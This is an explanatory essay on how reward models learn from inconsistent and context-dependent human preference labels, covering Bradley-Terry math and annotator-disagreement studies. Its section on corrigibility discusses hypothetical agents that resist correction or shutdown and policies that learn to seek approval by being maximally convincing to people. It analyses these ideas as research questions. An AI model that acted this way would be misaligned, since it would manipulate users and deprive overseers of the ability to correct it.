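# Inconsistent and context-dependent human preference labels in reward modeling

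## How human comparisons become a reward, and why inconsistent labels matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second neural network learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network rates highly. Developers of most large chat assistants have used some version of RLHF. But the picks conflict, because annotators disagree with each other, one person may choose differently on another day, and companies give annotators conflicting instructions. Researchers don't yet know what a model learns from such labels. It could end up with goals that change from one context to the next, or training could average the conflicting picks into a single consistent goal that nobody chose.

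### From paired answers to a policy

Developers collect comparisons partly because people find them easier to give than worked examples. An evaluator does not need to perform a task near-optimally to judge it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

The best-known early system is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and each pair yields one comparison label, which records the answer the annotator preferred. From these labels the researchers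 trained a reward model, a network that gives each prompt and answer a single score. Finally, the language model, called the policy at this stage, answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy toward higher scores.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. They left for later work how it performs where people disagree about the right behavior.

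### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, state as follows. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

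The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

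loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ).

Suppose a user asks how to replace a light switch. Answer A gives the steps, and answer B advises calling an electrician. If the reward model scores A higher than B by a margin of 1, each label favoring A adds 0.31 to the loss and each label favoring B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 labels favor A, the total loss is lowest at a margin of log(73/27), almost exactly 1. Given enough data and capacity, the reward model's margin therefore encodes the share of labels favoring each answer.

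Scores on a single scale also force the predicted preferences to be transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, by the sum of the two margins. Raheja and Pochhi note that people's preferences can run in a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reader might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone. Groups can produce cycles even if every member is consistent. If one annotator ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for that group are all equal, so the reward model would predict an even split on every pair, though the group has a two-thirds majority on each.

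### From scores to behavior

A policy that chased the score without restraint could drift into text that the reward model rates highly for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where y is an answer that the policy writes, KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the weight on the penalty. A smaller β always means stronger optimization. The ideal solution has a simple form:

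π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β. Z(x) cancels when two answers are compared, so the odds of A over B are the starting odds times exp(margin/β). If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, then at β = 1 the policy would produce A over B as often as annotators preferred it, and at a smaller β it would favor the majority's answer more heavily than the annotators did. Real training only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy to the comparison labels without a separate reward model. DPO still relies on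 the Bradley-Terry assumption, so inconsistent labels remain a problem.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training the policy. The developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 16, the kept answer has about an 81% chance of being in the top tenth of the policy's answers by reward, compared with 10% for a single draw. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β.

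### What a 73% majority can hide

Researchers measure the consistency of labels mainly with two statistics. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose alike. Kappa corrects that figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With two options that annotators pick equally often overall, chance agreement is 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% majority. If every comparison in a dataset had that majority, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 61% of them (0.73² + 0.27²), for a kappa of only 0.21, which is rather weak agreement for a margin that looks like a clear preference.

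The margin and these statistics don't show why the labels conflict. At least three situations could produce the 73 labels for the light-switch instructions.

Different people may hold different, stable preferences. In that case, 73% of annotators would always choose A and 27% would always choose B, so their disagreement would show which annotators prefer which option.

Alternatively, each annotator might be inconsistent, choosing A on 73% of occasions and giving the same answer twice only 61% of the time. Some of this inconsistency comes from carelessness or fatigue, but some follows a pattern. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or presentation when the content is the same, and an order effect is a change caused by which option comes first. Random errors that affect all comparisons equally shrink the gaps between the model's scores but preserve their order, whereas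 patterned errors can reverse it. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too.

Labels may also conflict because annotators received different instructions. One group might have been told to pick the more helpful answer and another to pick the safer one. Even with complete agreement within each group, the pooled labels would split 73 to 27 if the first group supplied 73% of them. More careful annotators would not remove this split, because no annotator is being inconsistent.

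A reward model that receives only the prompt and the two answers gets the same training signal in all these cases. It averages over hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a label but is not part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the order of the answers or the instruction sheet. If the context is in the prompt, for example because the user mentions being a licensed electrician, the reward model can score the same two answers differently. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not necessarily uncover the hidden context. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed population cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

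### Why coherence bears on correction

Inconsistent labels also bear on corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. In the original statement, MIRI's *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They argued that a capable agent with a single objective has reason to resist correction. Such an agent ranks possible futures by its current utility function, U. If its programmers replace U, the future will usually contain less of what U measures, so by its own ranking the agent should prevent the change, even if it knows that the programmers never intended U. They credit the general idea to earlier work, including a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. They illustrated the difficulty with an agent that gets utility either from its normal work or from shutting down after someone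 presses a button. They proved that if shutting down yields too little utility, the agent will give up some utility to keep the button from being pressed, and if it yields too much, the agent will give up some to get it pressed. Balancing the two removes both incentives in the simplest version, but they knew of no design that met all their requirements. Yudkowsky later drew the stronger conclusion that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", that is, to choosing actions for their outcomes.

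The argument presupposes a coherent objective, meaning one consistent ranking of outcomes that holds in every context. Conflicting training signals are one proposed reason why a learned system might not have one. The closest developed version of this idea is shard theory. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) proposes that reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it, in the contexts that activated them, so that a learner accumulates many context-triggered drives ("shards") and no explicit utility function. Udell writes about reinforcement in general, and applying the idea to annotators who disagree is a further step. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) adds that a system can push toward an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. However, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced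 AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) finds some pressure toward coherence, because an agent with inconsistent preferences is liable to lose things it values. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a possible route to coherence, in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Grace doubts that self-correction reliably ends in coherence, since an agent with a cycle of preferences among fruits could repair one link and create an equally inconsistent cycle. Udell expects that shards which negotiated perfectly would together act much like one blended utility function. It seems to us that independent evidence from trained models, more than these arguments, would have to settle how far this pressure moves systems toward coherence.

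### Three possible outcomes

In the light switch example, suppose that annotators rewarded practical instructions in conversations with tradespeople and caution in conversations with parents. The policy could learn contextual objectives, which are goals that change with the prompt or situation. It would then pursue usefulness with tradespeople and caution with parents, with nothing connecting the two goals. Or it could learn one averaged objective, a fixed trade-off between usefulness and caution that it applies to everyone. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI systems, makes nearly the same distinction between "if-else compromises" and "weighted compromises" among goals.

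A third possibility, which discussions usually omit, is that the policy learns one rule that takes context as an input, such as "give the answer that the person judging this conversation will approve of". It would answer tradespeople and parents differently, as it would under contextual objectives, but its goal would be the same in both cases. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect policies to favor goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and one of their examples is the goal of being maximally convincing to humans. When labels conflict, approval earns reward in every context, while usefulness and caution each earn it only in some. If Ngo and colleagues are right, inconsistent labels might make a single approval-seeking rule more likely.

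A rule of this kind and a set of contextual objectives can be written in the same notation. The forum essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* writes utility as a function of both outcome and context, and any collection of separate goals fits that form. For correction, the important difference is whether a policy acting in one context gives weight to what happens in others. A policy whose goal is approval in every conversation has reason to protect its future ability to get it. So does a policy with an averaged objective, if its goal extends beyond the current conversation. A policy whose goals change when the context changes has less reason to defend the goals it will have afterward, although it might still resist interruption within a single long task.

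The outcomes should also lead to different behavior. A policy with an averaged objective should make the same trade-off for tradespeople and parents, even when the prompt identifies the audience. A policy with contextual objectives and one with a single approval rule should both change their answers, so observing a change would not distinguish between them. A more informative test would use an unfamiliar audience with known tastes, such as building inspectors who dislike both answers. A policy that follows the approval rule should adapt to the inspectors, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a policy that learned separate goals in the two old settings.

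## Disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Early RLHF papers usually reported annotator agreement in a sentence or two. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired contractors from the same vendors without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found lower agreement, about 63% on roughly 320 comparisons, but they compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers and suspected that their sample was unrepresentative. OpenAI's contractors had detailed written instructions and a shared chat room for questions, while Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.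 Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that AI annotators matched domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human annotators.

An average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. A rate of 73% would imply an 84% majority on each comparison if all were equally contested, but real comparisons are not. The same rate could come from unanimity on some pairs and an even split on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several individual labels per pair, and until recently, public datasets either had one annotator per pair or gave only a combined label.

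### How often annotators diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels behind two large datasets. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, either calling a tie or picking an answer and marking it as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who read both answers but gave each its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant. NVIDIA's original release had only 10,000 pairs because it left out those with high disagreement.

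Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, even though this measure is lenient toward small differences. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-step scale a disagreement between opposite extremes counts sixteen times as much as one between neighboring steps.

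Annotators can diverge on a pair even when most people would prefer the same answer. Leaving ties aside, if 88% of people preferred answer A on every pair, four annotators would disagree on 40% of pairs. Some of the disagreement was much sharper, however. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, at least one annotator found A significantly better and at least one found B significantly better. The same was true of 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs.

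### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
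|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
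| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer covered style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, and the other was a 53-word reply to the effect that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and a reader's choice depends mostly on how much advice they want.

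Annotators disagreed for a different reason when a request was underspecified. A user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other agreed to play along and printed the program's command prompt. Each answer fits a reasonable reading of the request. The reading an annotator has in mind is a form of hidden context, and it would lead them to mark down the answer that doesn't fit it.

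The datasets differ most on refusals, probably because of their prompts. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data that crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behavior. The mix of causes of disagreement therefore depends on the prompts a developer chooses as well as the annotators it hires.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and how annotators interpret unclear requests influence more than 75% of them. If they are right, the usual practice of treating dissenting labels as noise discards information about what people want.

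### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label separately. On test pairs, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 means both answers scored the same.

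| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. This is partly an effect of the training data, since a majority label is the same whether the vote was four to none or three to one. Surprisingly, the model trained on all the labels, including the dissenting ones, gave diverging and agreed pairs almost the same probability (0.663 and 0.669, or reward margins of roughly 0.68 and 0.70).

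Both models were less confident about ties, so they could recognize answers of similar quality. Answers that divide annotators often differ greatly, as the two necklace answers do, and the models seem to have treated a large difference as a sign of a clear preference.

Zhang and colleagues call this behavior "decisive", a word that fits the majority-label models better than the others. On MultiPref, the majority-label model had an average confidence of 0.762 but predicted only 66.3% of individual annotators' choices. The model trained on all the labels had an average confidence of 0.647 and an accuracy of 64.8%, which is close to ideal on average. However, its confidence was about the same whether annotators agreed or disagreed, so it was too low where they agreed.

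The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where diverging pairs got somewhat lower probabilities than agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on this dataset to predict the 1-to-5 scores directly. When the models were trained on all the labels, the average gap between the two answers' predicted scores was 0.573 on diverging pairs and 0.676 on agreed ones, so the predictions partly reflected the disagreement. On strongly diverging pairs, however, the gap was 0.692, slightly larger than on agreed pairs.

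Language models used as judges behaved similarly. Developers often have a strong model compare two answers, both to evaluate systems and to replace human annotators. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Such a judge would give developers more consistent labels than people do, but the consistency would come from the judge's own biases.

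### Predicting a spread of rewards

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot always distinguish disagreement from indifference, even with plenty of labels. If half of all readers love an answer and half hate it, the best margin between its score and its rival's may be 0, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that Bradley-Terry models can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

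Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean and a variance. (Distributional preference learning is an earlier method of this kind.) The method models an annotator's label by drawing one reward from each answer's distribution and taking the difference. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything beyond 1.5 as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the shares that annotators gave. Unlike a single score for each answer, this can distinguish pairs that annotators mostly call ties from pairs on which they have strong but opposing preferences. Suppose the difference has a mean of zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts a tie 68% of the time and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts a tie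 13% of the time and a significant preference, for one side or the other, 62% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ranked test pairs by how much disagreement each model predicted, and scored the rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random pair on which annotators strongly diverged ranks above a random pair on which they agreed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that give each response a single score, a smaller gap between the two scores counted as a prediction of disagreement. On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.458 for the majority-label Bradley-Terry model and 0.615 for the model with means and variances. On HelpSteer2, the best model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the better Bradley-Terry model.

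The gain on MultiPref did not reduce accuracy at predicting preferences. It is still modest, because a model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on 38% of the time. Part of this error may come from the labels, since a few annotators can all agree by chance on a divisive pair. Size alone was not enough either, as a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained on other data, scored 0.400.

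A learned variance also needs careful interpretation. Fang and colleagues write the chance that an annotator prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where r is an answer's mean reward, s is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't settle how large the spread is. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs for slight and significant preferences supply a scale. Fang and colleagues instead add labels for whether each answer clears a low and a high bar for quality. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time, its mean lies midway between the bars and its standard deviation is half the distance between them. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and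 HelpSteer2. But most preference datasets lack such labels, so they generated them from other reward models or AI judges, and the resulting spread partly reflects those systems' judgments.

### Is the disagreement taste or error?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats dissenting labels mostly as mistakes, which would make these disagreements matter less. It estimates that the share of wrong labels in common preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, where 50% would be no better than chance on a two-way choice. This estimate assumes that each pair has a correct label, which is in dispute for the necklace answers. The paper does accept that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

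The evidence that annotators disagree because of taste has weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, and three of them working independently agreed only moderately on those causes (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Answers also differ in length on many pairs where annotators agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement. Errors can also produce disagreement that looks like a difference in taste. One HelpSteer2 user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One answer named an algorithm for factoring integers and the other an algorithm for listing primes. Neither algorithm finds generators, and an annotator who didn't know the mathematics would have had little except style to judge by.

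If stable differences in taste caused most disagreements, the same two people should disagree about the same answers however they are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested something close to this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each pair twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. Overall agreement on which answer was better was similar in the two formats, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40, but the sharp disagreements fell on mostly different items. The overlap between the two sets of sharp disagreements was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. By our estimate, unrelated sets would have overlapped by 0.10 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous".

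This is evidence against the idea that annotators have fixed tastes, though weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Two annotators can rank a pair of answers identically and still give very different scores because one marks more harshly, and that disagreement would appear only in the scores. The study also complicates the comparison between Zhang and colleagues' datasets, because MultiPref's annotators chose between answers while HelpSteer2's scored them. The gap between 39% and 24% may partly reflect the form of the question.

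Annotators sometimes disagree because the answers are close in quality. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. People with firm preferences would probably not change their minds so easily, which suggests that many of the original disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria, although some people may have deferred to their colleagues.

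Gooding and Mansoor then trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate mixture, and a random selection. The mixture produced the most accurate model on held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For coherence, the correlation was 0.54 with the mixture, 0.35 with the highest-agreement set and −0.13 with the lowest. For factual consistency, the highest-agreement set had the highest correlation, at 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the mixture. Their explanation is that high agreement usually reflects an obvious gap in quality, so a model trained only on such pairs can rely on superficial features.

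These results are evidence against discarding every contested pair, as NVIDIA did with its most contested ones, but they don't show that annotators disagreed because of taste. Evenly split labels pull a single score in opposite directions whether the cause is taste or carelessness, so the lowest-agreement set would be expected to give a poor result either way. Gooding and Mansoor also studied only summarization, where the source text limits what a good answer can be.

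People may also choose differently because they find both answers acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts on locally contested subjects such as language, religion and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three AI answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only one winner per prompt would discard other acceptable answers, and that the 79% is probably an underestimate.

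The 79% figure is less striking given that participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, any given answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of three people, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers, so chance would produce the observed result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a Bradley-Terry model would not have to discard either answer, since it could give both high scores with a small margin between them.

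The individual judgments still matter for reading comparison labels, because in 225 of 321 cases a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. A forced choice turns such a judgment into a preference, so two people who were happy with both answers may appear to disagree. Forced choice can't explain most of the divergence in MultiPref, because its annotators could call a tie and Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with only weak preferences.

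Zhang and colleagues seem to have good evidence that visible errors cause a minority of disagreements, but weaker evidence that most of the rest come from individual taste. With one label per person, we can't tell settled tastes from passing ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no underlying preference, and annotators who contradict themselves could produce many of the same splits. Researchers would have to show the same pair to the same person again to tell these cases apart.

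## Disagreement of annotators with themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets ask the same person the same question twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two that come close. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators often contradict themselves, and that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Both datasets contain scores rather than comparisons, and scores can shift without changing which answer a person prefers, so they are indirect evidence about reward models trained on comparisons.

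### Matching similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for pairs of prompts that the same annotator had scored and that had similar embeddings. The similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no annotator scored an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the annotators' own shifts.

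By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The two PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, since a typical annotator would be unlikely to reach 56% if only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. The median probably comes from a much larger pool described in the paper's appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold and has 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%). PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt side by side, so much of this pool may consist of different answers to the same prompt, which annotators are supposed to score differently. Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same answer.

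The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. They expected the prompts in each of the other four pairs to score differently. For example, they thought a question about the personal details a school records should score higher than one about how it records grades. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, annotators made the expected distinction.

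A stricter count in the same paper avoids this. It includes only cases where an annotator scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart, or scored the milder of two unequal requests more than 15 points higher. That leaves 78 of 673 cases (11.6%), a better estimate of how often people contradicted themselves, although it depends on one researcher's reading of the prompts.

More annotators would even out score changes that go in both directions but not a framing effect that many annotators share, as two of the equivalent pairs show. One pair asked about reverse-engineering software for security research. About 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the average moved by only 1.1 points because the changes went both ways. The other pair described the same dangerous act in different technical terms. A similar share of annotators (24%) made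 large changes, including one who gave scores of 100 and 0, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because many annotators shared the framing effect.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these contradictions using the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Constructed preferences are judgments that people form from whatever seems important at that moment. In one classic result, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

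In 44 PRISM cases, one annotator scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types to see how often each occurs.

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Share | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the task requires an answer | 25 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
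| Constructed preference | View formed on the spot | 14 | 32% | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Real view that is not yet firm | 1 | 2% | Use for training |

In their main example of a non-attitude, a user wrote "Hello", the model said hello back and offered help, and the same annotator scored this answer 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An example of a constructed preference is a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. A reader could see this answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. In an example of a measurement artifact, one annotator gave scores of 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words.

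The sample has only 44 pairs, three of which come from the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because the scores differed, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The sorting also required interpretation. A coder judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. However, an annotator with no view of the greeting itself might still have scored it by comparing it with the other answers on the screen.

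Repeating questions doesn't reveal differences in interpretation between annotators, because one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting will each give consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect these differences.

### Why the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise

If inconsistent annotators erred equally in both directions, they would have about the same average scores as everyone else. To test this on PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

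inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of that annotator's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their scores were not random.

Annotators with ratios above the median scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful than the rest, and annotators' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores. Pooling everyone's scores therefore gives a more permissive result than using only the more consistent annotators, and hiring more people with the same mix of habits would not change that.

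PluriHarms also simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, meaning a score above 50. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of these verdicts. According to its appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the five came from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two groups (28 of 150), and filtering alone would have flipped about 11%. Some close verdicts would flip under any division of the annotators, and the paper doesn't compare these results with random halves.

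The link between inconsistency and permissiveness seems robust but is harder to interpret. An annotator who scores the school-grades question 10 and the personal-details question 60 draws a distinction that the researchers endorse, yet this raises the annotator's ratio. Someone who scores everything about privacy 90 gets a low ratio. Strict annotators may look more consistent partly because they draw fewer distinctions, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators would favor one set of values over another. Developers also couldn't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it.

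### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that inconsistent annotators weren't paying attention, so clearer tasks and better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and subject in ways that carelessness alone would not explain. Their reply is convincing for the framing effect on the dangerous request, where scores moved mostly in one direction, but less so for the greetings, because someone clicking through quickly would leave the same record as someone with no opinion.

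They take more seriously the objection that researchers already have suitable noise models. A reward model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator, or allow for some items being harder to judge. They reply that the types of response need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about a person's values, whereas a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays the same. They accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. A richer noise model could in principle also correct a lean toward permissiveness, but it would need annotator identities and repeated questions, which most preference datasets lack. The reply therefore seems stronger as a criticism of the data than of the models.

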